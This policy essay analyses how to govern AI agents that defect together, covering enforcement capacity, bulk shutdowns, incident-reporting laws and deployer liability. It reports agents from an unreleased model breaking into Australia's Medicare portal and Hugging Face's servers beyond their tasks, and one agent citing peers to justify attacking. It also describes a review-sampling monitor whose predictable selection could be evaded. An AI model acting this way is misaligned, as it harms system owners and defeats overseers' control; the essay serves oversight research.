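A shared model was not enough to produce this; the copies also needed a shared cue. Copies of GPT-6 Sol with identical prompts and no ID number were unanimous in 39% of groups, close to the 33% expected by chance. The July breach fits this pattern, because the attackers came from the small minority of agents that had found the message board. But turning up for a task is harmless, and Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether copies break rules in unison. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) assumes that copies coordinate. It concludes that if every copy in a lineage must act alike, the lineage can't hedge by keeping some copies aligned and others self-directed, and full alignment becomes harder to sustain.

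Using models from several developers may help less than hoped. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each model's behaviour that price correction did not explain. This part was more similar between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half that of a single model. In the paper's simulated market, agreement among the agents was useful while their information was accurate. But when every agent read the same false claim that the stock was overpriced, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

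Seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs, and Ross and colleagues say that other domains remain an open question. But other work points the same way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance, and warns that counting providers may overstate diversity. Ganesh and colleagues found that mixing models did not reduce the risks of convergence in their groups of agents.

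### Sanctions reach firms, and agents need an off switch

The deterrence model is about firms because fines are imposed on people and companies. An agent has no savings to lose, and nobody knows whether the threat of shutdown would influence it as a fine influences a firm. The clearing model is about agents because once an agent ignores its deployer, someone has to stop it technically, by ending its process or taking away its access, or physically, by switching off the machine.

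Some agents may respond to what other agents get away with. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) sets up games in which AI agents benefit from colluding only if enough of them do it, which is the same structure as the deterrence model. In July, one agent justified its part in the attack partly by noting that its peers were doing it. This seems closer to the influence of acquaintances in Sah's work than to a calculation of K/N, and a single remark can't show that agents weigh the odds of punishment.

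Deterring deployers makes defection less common, but it doesn't help enforcers stop agents that all defect at once. A firm that expects to pay for damage will give its agents fewer permissions, watch them more closely and avoid models with a bad record. Under gradual erosion, where agents defect independently, cutting the daily chance of defection from 1% to 0.2% means that 10,000 agents produce 20 cases a day instead of 100, which leaves the 20 teams with time to spare. If the agents are perfectly correlated, the same cut makes a mass defection five times rarer, which is valuable, but all 10,000 still defect when it happens. By then a fine can't undo the defection, and the teams are no faster than before.

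### Automated enforcers

A second reply is that enforcers can use AI too. If software let each of the 20 teams stop 500 agents a day instead of 5, K would rise to 10,000, and the teams would clear 70,000 agents in a week if the agents weren't multiplying. But if the agents grew by 20% a day, the tipping point would be 50,000, so the teams could not contain 70,000.

Automated enforcers may also share the faults of the agents they police. Ezaki and colleagues asked four models to select about 1% of customer requests at random for human review, a standard way to supervise more cases than anyone can read. In one batch of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol chose 17. An auditor who checked only its selection rate would have noticed little wrong, but all 17 were among the 18 requests whose ID numbers fell in the lowest 1% of the range, so anyone who knew the rule and controlled the numbers could have avoided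 review. In an earlier batch of the same size, Gemini 3.8 Flash selected no requests and Claude Sonnet 5 selected two.

This fault is easy to repair. When ordinary software supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly. Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating the randomness in trusted code, and a regulator could also let the code make the selection. But a fault that nobody has found yet is hard to repair. If enforcement agents run on the same model as the agents they police, whatever triggers the defection may disable the enforcers at the same time. K would then drop just when N jumps. The investigators of the July breach took a milder form of this risk when they had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of its own copies.

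### Stopping all of them at once

When many agents defect at once, a bulk action helps more than extra staff because the time it takes does not depend on how many have defected. If the teams can stop K agents a day and a bulk action takes D days to decide on and carry out, the bulk action is faster whenever more than K·D agents have defected. With K at 100 and D at one day, that means 101 agents or more. For 70,000 defectors, doubling the staff cuts the time from 700 days to 350, while the bulk action cuts it to one.

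Staff are still needed to stop the agents that the bulk action misses. If the remaining agents grow by 20% a day, the 20 teams can stop them all only if fewer than 500 are left, so a bulk action against 70,000 agents has to catch more than 99.3% of them. The checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July suggests that such coverage is difficult even for a company searching its own machines.

The drawback of a bulk action is that it also stops agents that have done nothing wrong. Suppose a million agents run on one model, a bulk action takes effect after one day, the model then stays off for three days, and the agents' numbers don't grow back. An agent-day is one agent running, or standing idle, for one day.

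| Defecting agents | Agent-days of defection if teams stop them one by one | Agent-days of defection with a bulk action | Agent-days of useful work lost to the bulk action | Harm per day of defection, relative to a lost day of useful work, at which the bulk action breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2,450 | 700 | 2,997,900 | 1,713 |
| 7,000 | 245,000 | 7,000 | 2,979,000 | 12.5 |
| 70,000 | 24,500,000 | 70,000 | 2,790,000 | 0.11 |

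With 700 defectors, shutting down the model is worth it only if a defecting agent does about 1,700 times as much harm in a day as a compliant agent does good. Agents that attack a hospital may do that much harm, but agents that send spam are very unlikely to. With 70,000 defectors, the shutdown is worth it even if a defecting agent does only about a ninth as much harm in a day as a compliant agent does good. When enforcers stop agents one by one, the total harm grows with the square of the number of defectors, because there are more of them and each runs for longer on average before it is stopped. The amount of useful work lost in a shutdown barely changes.

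The table treats every lost day as equally harmful, which understates the harm of bulk action. Stopping an agent that sorts holiday photos does little harm, but people may die if an agent that dispatches ambulances is stopped. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions increasingly depend on a few cloud and model providers, each of which becomes a single point of failure. This concentration lets enforcers stop many agents at once by acting against one provider, but it also makes them reluctant to do so, because critical functions could stop too. Stock exchanges accept a similar trade-off when they halt trading for everyone.

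A narrower bulk action disrupts less. Revoking one deployer's credential stops a thousand agents instead of a million, and removing only the ability to make payments leaves the rest of an agent's work intact. But someone has to build these divisions in advance. OpenAI's test agents, for example, shared a login, so revoking it could not have stopped only the agents on the message board.

Bulk shutdowns can also weaken deterrence. A deployer that loses its agents whenever another deployer's copies defect gains nothing from its own good behaviour, unless the authorities restore careful firms' agents first.

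## Incident reporting laws and the Australian Medicare portal case

Incident reporting laws address the problem that officials can't stop an agent they don't know about. Australia had no such law for AI in 2026. Officials there learned from an email to a public inbox that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, and staff noticed the email a day and a half after it arrived.

### The Medicare breach

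Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, has a website where researchers can look up aggregate statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to send instructions to the Medicare site's server through the public query page, without an account or password. According to OpenAI, it read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created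 a small test file. It obtained both public and non-public data.

Nobody noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of agent runs, begun after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, in a daily inbox check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said investigators would also ask why government systems had failed to detect it.

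The dates usually given, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart, but they come from different time zones, and the real gap was just under 83 days. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the government.

### The hearing and the review

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He called the company's response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI promises to notify affected parties immediately and is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. This makes it harder for the company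 to oppose a reporting deadline later, though such support is easy to offer after the event.

The government commissioned a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations, but it did not publish the findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the review found no access to sensitive personal data. This is plausible, since the site held aggregate data, but outsiders can't check it. The public evidence is OpenAI's own account and ministers' statements, such as Albanese's remark that "the clear indication" was that the agent had obtained nobody's personal details.

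Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal". But one of those sites belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare, and the agent had tried to get non-public data from it before turning to Medicare.

The third recommendation is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting that would include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports. This wording would cover the Medicare case. But the recommendations create no duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

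### How a reporting duty works

A reporting law can define an incident by harm, such as a death or a damaged power station, or by behaviour, such as an agent getting past a block. The Medicare agent did little harm, so a definition based on serious harm would not cover that incident.

The reporting period normally starts at the next step, awareness, when the company learns of the incident or has enough facts to suspect one. This is fair, because companies can't report what they don't know, but it doesn't address late detection. If Australian law had required OpenAI to report within an hour of discovery, the government would still have waited up to 54 days. Starting the period at awareness also rewards companies for not looking. OpenAI searched its old logs and ended up apologising to a parliament, but a developer that never searches will never have to report what its logs contain.

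A separate duty to search for incidents would help. If a law gave developers 14 days to review every test run with internet access, and another 48 hours to report what they found, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 5 July, six days before its agents got into Hugging Face. Software would have to review most of the billions of runs, and it would miss some incidents.

Once the reporting period begins, the company has to balance speed against accuracy. After two days it may know only that an agent did something odd on someone else's server. The usual solution is to file a short first report and send the details later. The EU's rules explicitly allow an incomplete first report.

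The law also has to specify who receives reports. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and officials took nine days to pass it up. A dedicated office with someone on duty at night could have saved most of that time. But the company and its victim may be in different countries. Under California's SB 53, a developer reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so it could file on time while the Australian government remained unaware of the incident. On 21 September, Albanese and 21 other leaders signed a call for governments to share reports of serious incidents, according to Biometric Update. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign.

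Finally, the recipient must be able to act on the report. Services Australia could fix the flaw in its own website, and would probably have done so in June if someone had told it then. A regulator might warn other agencies, demand logs or impose a fine. An email about a "security vulnerability" led to a repair, but according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

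### The rules applied to the Medicare case

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Two of the definition's four parts cover deaths or injuries that result when a developer loses control of a model or when someone steals or tampers with its weights. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Medicare case, because the agent hurt nobody and attacked a government server, not OpenAI's controls.

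New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar definitions but allows only 72 hours for reporting. It probably would not have covered the Medicare portal case either.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents within 15 days. These incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The deadline is ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then. In any case, a research model under evaluation is not a high-risk system in this sense.

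The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models fits the case better. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But it is doubtful whether this breach was serious enough, or whether the Code applies to a model that OpenAI had not released in the EU. Any report would also have gone to regulators in Brussels rather than Australia.

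The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI says its agent breached the Medicare site during an evaluation of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably exclude the case on both grounds.

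In November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom presented a state report that recommends cutting the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the newspaper Al Bayan, governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law. The state report also proposes powers to order a shutdown.

The table uses 12 August as the day of discovery and counts days from the breach. Each due date is when a report would have been due if the rule had been in force and had covered the case.

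| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Due date for the Medicare breach | Would the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | 15 days | 27 August (day 69) | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August (day 57) | Probably not |
| Article 73 | Depends on postponed high-risk rules | Up to 15 days | 27 August (day 69) | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, signed by OpenAI | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August (day 59) | Doubtful |
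| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | 15 days | 27 August (day 69), if the clock starts at discovery | Probably not |
| California's proposal | Recommendation | 48 hours | 14 August (day 56) | Depends on the definition |
| Australia's plan | Legislation due in 2027 | Undecided | Unknown | Very likely |

Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours brings the report forward by 13 days, which is useful, but most of the rules in the table would probably not have required a report at all. Legislators who want to hear about cases like the Medicare one should therefore change the definition of a reportable incident before they shorten the deadline.

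Congress may also limit what the states can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published an outline of a version that would instead keep state laws more protective than the federal one. The text of that version has not yet appeared.

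### Near misses and slow erosion

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Aviation learned to collect reports of near misses after a crash in December 1974, when an airliner hit a ridge near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976.

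Pooling also reveals trends that no single developer can see. Suppose 20 developers each average two near misses a year, and the average rises to three. A developer that sees three cases can't conclude much, because it would see three or more in about one year out of three even if its average were still two. But the pooled total rises from 40 to 60, and if nothing had changed, chance would produce a total that high in fewer than one year out of 200. A regulator with the pooled figures could act on the trend before any of the cases turned into a disaster.

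The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs has found a similar gap in hospitals. According to MeriTalk's *VHA's AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says*, the department's health service has no standard process for managing the risks of AI chat tools, so it has no way to detect patterns.

Few countries could detect such a trend in AI incidents today. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment would miss any confidential arrangements.

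Severity thresholds hide a trend by excluding its early cases. If a law counts only injuries and billion-dollar losses, the total in the example above is zero in both years. Even Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define an AI incident as an event that has consequences such as injury, infringed rights or lost property, which leaves out near misses.

Some odd behaviour also fits no clear reporting category. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU Code's deadlines are for security breaches and serious harm, and the posts are not clearly either. OpenAI classed the posts as misalignment, but had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. It discussed the wiki publicly only after a Reuters story. In Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges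 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI says that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment in training, evaluation and deployment. The posts may have been harmless, but the first note that an agent left in OpenAI's package store in May was harmless too.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI's report to Australia led to a government taskforce, a parliamentary apology and plans for a new regulator. Suppose reporting an incident costs a firm c in bad press, inquiries and lost contracts. If the firm says nothing, the incident comes out anyway with probability p, and the firm then pays c plus a penalty s. A firm that cares only about money will report if p(c + s) is larger than c. If p is 10%, the penalty has to be more than nine times the cost of reporting. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so at those odds such a firm would report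 only if reporting cost it less than about $111,000.

A legislator can encourage companies to report incidents by raising the penalty for failing to do so, raising the chance of discovery or making reporting less risky. The Australian review's fourth recommendation is to reduce the risk by protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, much as existing rules limit how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyber incidents. Similarly, US pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A company might still report promptly and change nothing, so the protection should cover the disclosure but not a failure to fix the problem.

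Habituation is harder to deal with because it can reduce reporting without any dishonesty. An engineer may write a report the first time an agent tries to get round a login page, but by the fiftieth, the engineer may consider it normal and not report it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after seeing agents use an unauthorised channel. If near misses rise from 40 to 60 a year while the share that people report falls from 60% to 40%, the regulator receives 24 reports in both years and sees no change. Conversely, OpenAI's review of old runs will produce a burst of reports about events that happened months ago, which could be mistaken for a sudden worsening in agents' behaviour. Reports should therefore state when each event happened and how many runs the company searched. A regulator can also test the reporting rate by drawing a random sample of logs and checking how many of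 the incidents in it the company had reported.

There are still few public statistics on AI incidents. SB 53 does not require California's Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries until January 2027, so the public may not learn before then how many reports the state received in the law's first year.

### Reports during a sudden break

Reporting an incident does not stop it. In July, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. A report due in 15 days, or even 24 hours, could have arrived after the spread was over. The time available to respond may also be shrinking. HeadTopics reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. That is a politician's round figure, but if it is roughly right, an attacker could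 exploit a flaw before a 24-hour report about it was due.

Shorter deadlines help if the defection lasts for days. In the clearing model with 20% daily growth, a report that arrives after 15 days is early enough only if the outbreak began with 32 agents or fewer. The limit rises to 347 agents if the report arrives after 48 hours, and to 416 if it arrives after 24 hours. These figures assume that the company notices the defection immediately and that the teams start as soon as the report arrives, neither of which happened in the Medicare case.

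An early warning is most useful if the recipient can act on it to stop many agents at once. The report therefore has to identify something to switch off, such as a model, a credential or a network address, and reach someone with the authority to switch it off. A two-line message naming the model would be more useful in the first hour than a complete account two weeks later. It can also help potential victims, who can disconnect a system or change their passwords without waiting for a regulator.

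The July attack was one such opportunity. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, nobody knew whose agents were responsible. If a clearing house had sent every developer the attackers' addresses and methods that day and told them to search their logs, OpenAI might have found its runs before agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The warning would still have been too late for Hugging Face.

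Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before there is any incident to report, according to Biometric Update. He therefore wants developers to notify a regulator confidentially when a model has serious cyber capabilities and exposure is foreseeable. This would give the authorities time to prepare for a release. However, a duty that applied only to releases would not have covered the Medicare agent, because OpenAI was running an unreleased model in a test.

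## Deployer liability and the AI Agent Accountability Act

A company that has to pay for the harm its agents do has a reason to prevent that harm, even if no regulator inspects its logs. Liability can be civil, where a victim or public authority sues for money or a court order, or criminal, where a conviction brings fines or prison. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that few American laws and court decisions mention AI agents. After the Hugging Face breach, lawyers therefore had to work with a hacking law from 1986. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend that law to the companies behind the agents.

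### What the bill would change

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). One provision covers intruders who recklessly cause damage, meaning they ignore a known risk, but the access itself must still be intentional. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, suggests that a prosecutor could argue it is reckless to set a capable model to exploit software flaws with its safeguards off and some route to the internet. OpenAI did something close to this in July, but it could answer that nobody there meant to enter Hugging Face, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in. A company's criminal guilt also depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees,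 according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*.

The bill sets separate rules for developers and for operators, its word for deployers. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* gives the fullest summary. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop companies that commit, attempt or conspire to commit such offences.

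Sources describe the operator rule differently. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent acts recklessly, although recklessness normally means that a person saw a risk and ignored it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), describes a stricter test, under which the operator has to know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. Hawley himself wrote in a newspaper article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". The differences matter a lot to a shop that rents an agent to manage its stock, because the shop knows that it is running an agent but almost certainly doesn't know that the agent will break into a supplier's server. Hawley's version makes the most sense, because a court can judge how carefully the shop set the agent up.

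The developer rule is clearer. The words "had reason to know" matter because a rule that required actual knowledge would reward developers for never testing whether their agents can hack. OpenAI could not have claimed ignorance in July under either standard, since ExploitGym measures that ability. The dispute would have been about OpenAI's safeguards, which it would probably have had serious difficulty defending, because the agents shared one login and the run continued after the alert of 27 June.

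Hawley compares agents to faulty products, and Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, says he is pushing for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. The bill is milder, because it would protect developers that have reasonable safeguards. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents often do too much, too quickly, for humans to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Judges would have to decide whether these automated monitors are reasonable safeguards, and they have little experience of assessing them.

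The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a hiring agent that discriminates or a trading agent that loses a client's savings. Hawley had already sponsored a broader bill in 2025, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that victims could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

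Neither bill is close to becoming law. President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his own party. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still writing about what would happen if the Accountability Act passed. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

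### California and the European Union

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new right to sue. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else.

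That defence was already weak. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was in effect a separate entity, and held the airline to the chatbot's answer. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford white paper which argues that an AI system's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Under AB 316, victims in California don't have to win that argument again in each case. A non-profit called LASST has since sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, saying that the company can't avoid liability by claiming that "an AI did it". But OpenAI's public response, as Dickinson Wright describes it, is about its own conduct, such as the technical report it published and the model it held back, and AB 316 doesn't bar that kind of defence.

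The EU's Product Liability Directive goes further for some victims. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. When a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. The directive takes effect through national laws, so victims may have to wait in countries that pass theirs late.

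Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it. Claims are limited to death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, and exclude property and data used only for professional purposes. The directive is aimed at manufacturers, importers and firms that substantially modify a product, so a business that only runs an agent is not normally liable. The European Commission had proposed separate rules on fault in AI cases, which would have helped people suing deployers, but withdrew them in 2025. Claims against deployers therefore depend mostly on each country's ordinary negligence law.

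| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can be liable | What the other side has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | In force | Whoever breaks in | Intentional access without authorisation |
| Accountability Act, operator rule | Bill | Deployers | Knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage |
| Accountability Act, developer rule | Bill | Developers | No reasonable safeguards, and reason to know that the agent could hack |
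| AB 316 | In force | Adds nobody, but removes a defence | Everything that the underlying claim requires |
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Mainly manufacturers and importers | Defect, damage and a causal link, but no fault |

### Contracts that make the customer pay

Some developers are shifting liability to their customers even as legislators try to place it on developers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. But Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* reviewed the contracts of several agent platforms and found that most had only standard disclaimers and few addressed risks specific to agents.

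A contract like this decides which of the two companies pays, but it can't take away the rights of someone who never signed it. PYMNTS quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit as saying that these arrangements "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may scrutinize a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent. The contract may also give the developer little protection. If an agent at a small clinic injures a patient, who wins $50m from the developer, and the clinic has promised to cover the developer's losses but owns only $1m, the developer can recover at most $1m from the clinic.

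For smaller harms, the promise is worth its full value, which weakens the developer's reason to be careful. The clinic pays for every mistake but cannot retrain the model. It could insist on a discount or choose a safer product, but only if it can tell which products are safe. Contracts can also move liability to a party better able to handle it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* points to the payments industry, where some companies act as the "merchant of record" and accept part of the liability for a transaction. A similar company could act as an intermediary between agents and their customers.

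### How liability works before anyone is hurt

Suppose a firm's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $500m in harm. A precaution that costs $2m a year, such as better isolating the agent from the internet, would cut the chance to 0.2%. That lowers the expected harm from $5m to $1m a year, a saving of $4m, so the precaution is worth buying.

The firm counts only the harm it expects to pay for. If a court would hold it liable for half of the harms it causes, the precaution saves it 50% of $4m, or $2m, which is exactly what the precaution costs. A firm that cares only about money, and can pay the whole $500m, therefore buys the precaution only if its chance of being held liable is above 50%. That is the chance that the victim finds out which firm was responsible, sues it and wins. Removing a defence, as AB 316 does, can lead the firm to buy the precaution if it raises that chance from,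 say, 45% to 55%.

Now suppose the firm has only $100m in assets, so a $500m harm can cost it at most $100m. With a 50% chance of being liable, the precaution saves it half of 0.8% of $100m, or $0.4m, so the firm doesn't take the precaution. Even certain liability would raise the saving only to $0.8m. The firm would need more than $250m in assets before any legal rule based on compensation gave it a financial reason to do so. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and a start-up that rents a powerful model can easily be one.

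These calculations assume strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing. If a court accepts the $2m precaution as reasonable care, buying it removes all of the firm's expected liability rather than four-fifths of it. The solvent firm would then buy the precaution at any chance above 40%. The small firm would still decline, because at a 50% chance it would save only $0.5m.

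### When harm becomes hard to trace

A firm's chance of being held liable can fall without any change in the law. Suppose it starts at 90% because the firm runs a few agents, keeps their logs and has people who remember what each one does. The precaution then saves a solvent firm $3.6m, so the firm buys it. Over the years, the firm adds agents from other developers, which hand work to each other and delete their records when they finish. Victims find it harder to trace an agent to its principal, and the chance of liability falls to 40%. The precaution now saves the firm only $1.6m, so the firm drops it, although neither the precaution nor the danger has changed.

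If the chance falls by five percentage points a year, the firm drops the precaution in the ninth year. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because a harm with a 1% annual chance usually won't happen for decades. The increase in harm is visible only across the industry. With 100 such firms, the average rises from one $500m harm every five years to one every year.

A legislature can compensate for weak attribution by raising damages. If the chance of attributing harm to the solvent firm is 40%, the firm breaks even on the precaution when courts award 1.25 times the harm, and it bears the full expected cost of its conduct when they award 2.5 times. But someone has to notice that attribution has fallen, and larger awards don't deter a firm that couldn't pay the original ones.

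Small harms to many people are even harder to litigate. OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly spent someone's money without authorisation (ARI, *AI Liability Report*, 2025). If an agent wasted $30 for each of a million customers, they would lose $30m in total, but hardly any of them would hire a lawyer over $30. A class action can combine the claims, but customers who gave the agent different instructions may struggle to show that the same fault harmed them all. Many consumer contracts also require each customer to go to arbitration alone.

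Some of the damage from gradual erosion is not a legally recognised injury. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) describes a panel at which the lawyer Aaron Rieke said that negligence generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal link. If a bank's loan officer stops reading the agent's proposals, the bank may well have failed to take reasonable precautions, but nobody has a claim until a bad loan hurts someone. If the same happens at fifty banks and credit becomes scarce across a region, each bank can argue that the shortage would have happened without its own agent.

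Liability therefore works best against gradual erosion while the harm is large enough to sue over and still traceable to one company. A lawsuit then forces the company to hand over its records, and the public may learn more from them than from an incident report. Liability is least effective where many companies each cause a little of the harm.

### When many agents fail at once

A court awards damages years after an event, far too late to stop agents that spread within hours, as OpenAI's did in July.

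A court order is faster, because a judge can sometimes grant an emergency order within a day. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, and the Accountability Act would let attorneys general sue to stop hacking by agents. But the order has to name someone, and until 20 July nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The order also binds the company, not the agents, so it works only if the company can still stop them.

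A sudden break can leave even a rich company unable to pay the damages it owes. Suppose copies of one model defect at 200 businesses on the same day and cause $500m of harm at each, a total of $100bn. If the developer has $20bn in assets, victims could recover at most 20 cents from it for each dollar they lost, probably after years in bankruptcy court. If the chance of such a day is 1% a year, the expected harm is $1bn a year, but the developer stands to lose at most $200m of that. So it would refuse to pay $300m a year for a safeguard that removed the danger entirely. The businesses that deployed the agents might also be liable, but they would face claims on the same day, and some would go bankrupt too.

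Correlated agents cause the same problem for insurers as for enforcement teams. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $10m claim in a given year, expects to pay $100m a year. If the claims are independent, $200m nearly always covers them. If all the insured agents run on the same model and always fail together, the insurer needs $10bn in one year out of 100, and it would go bankrupt that year if it had set premiums for the average year.

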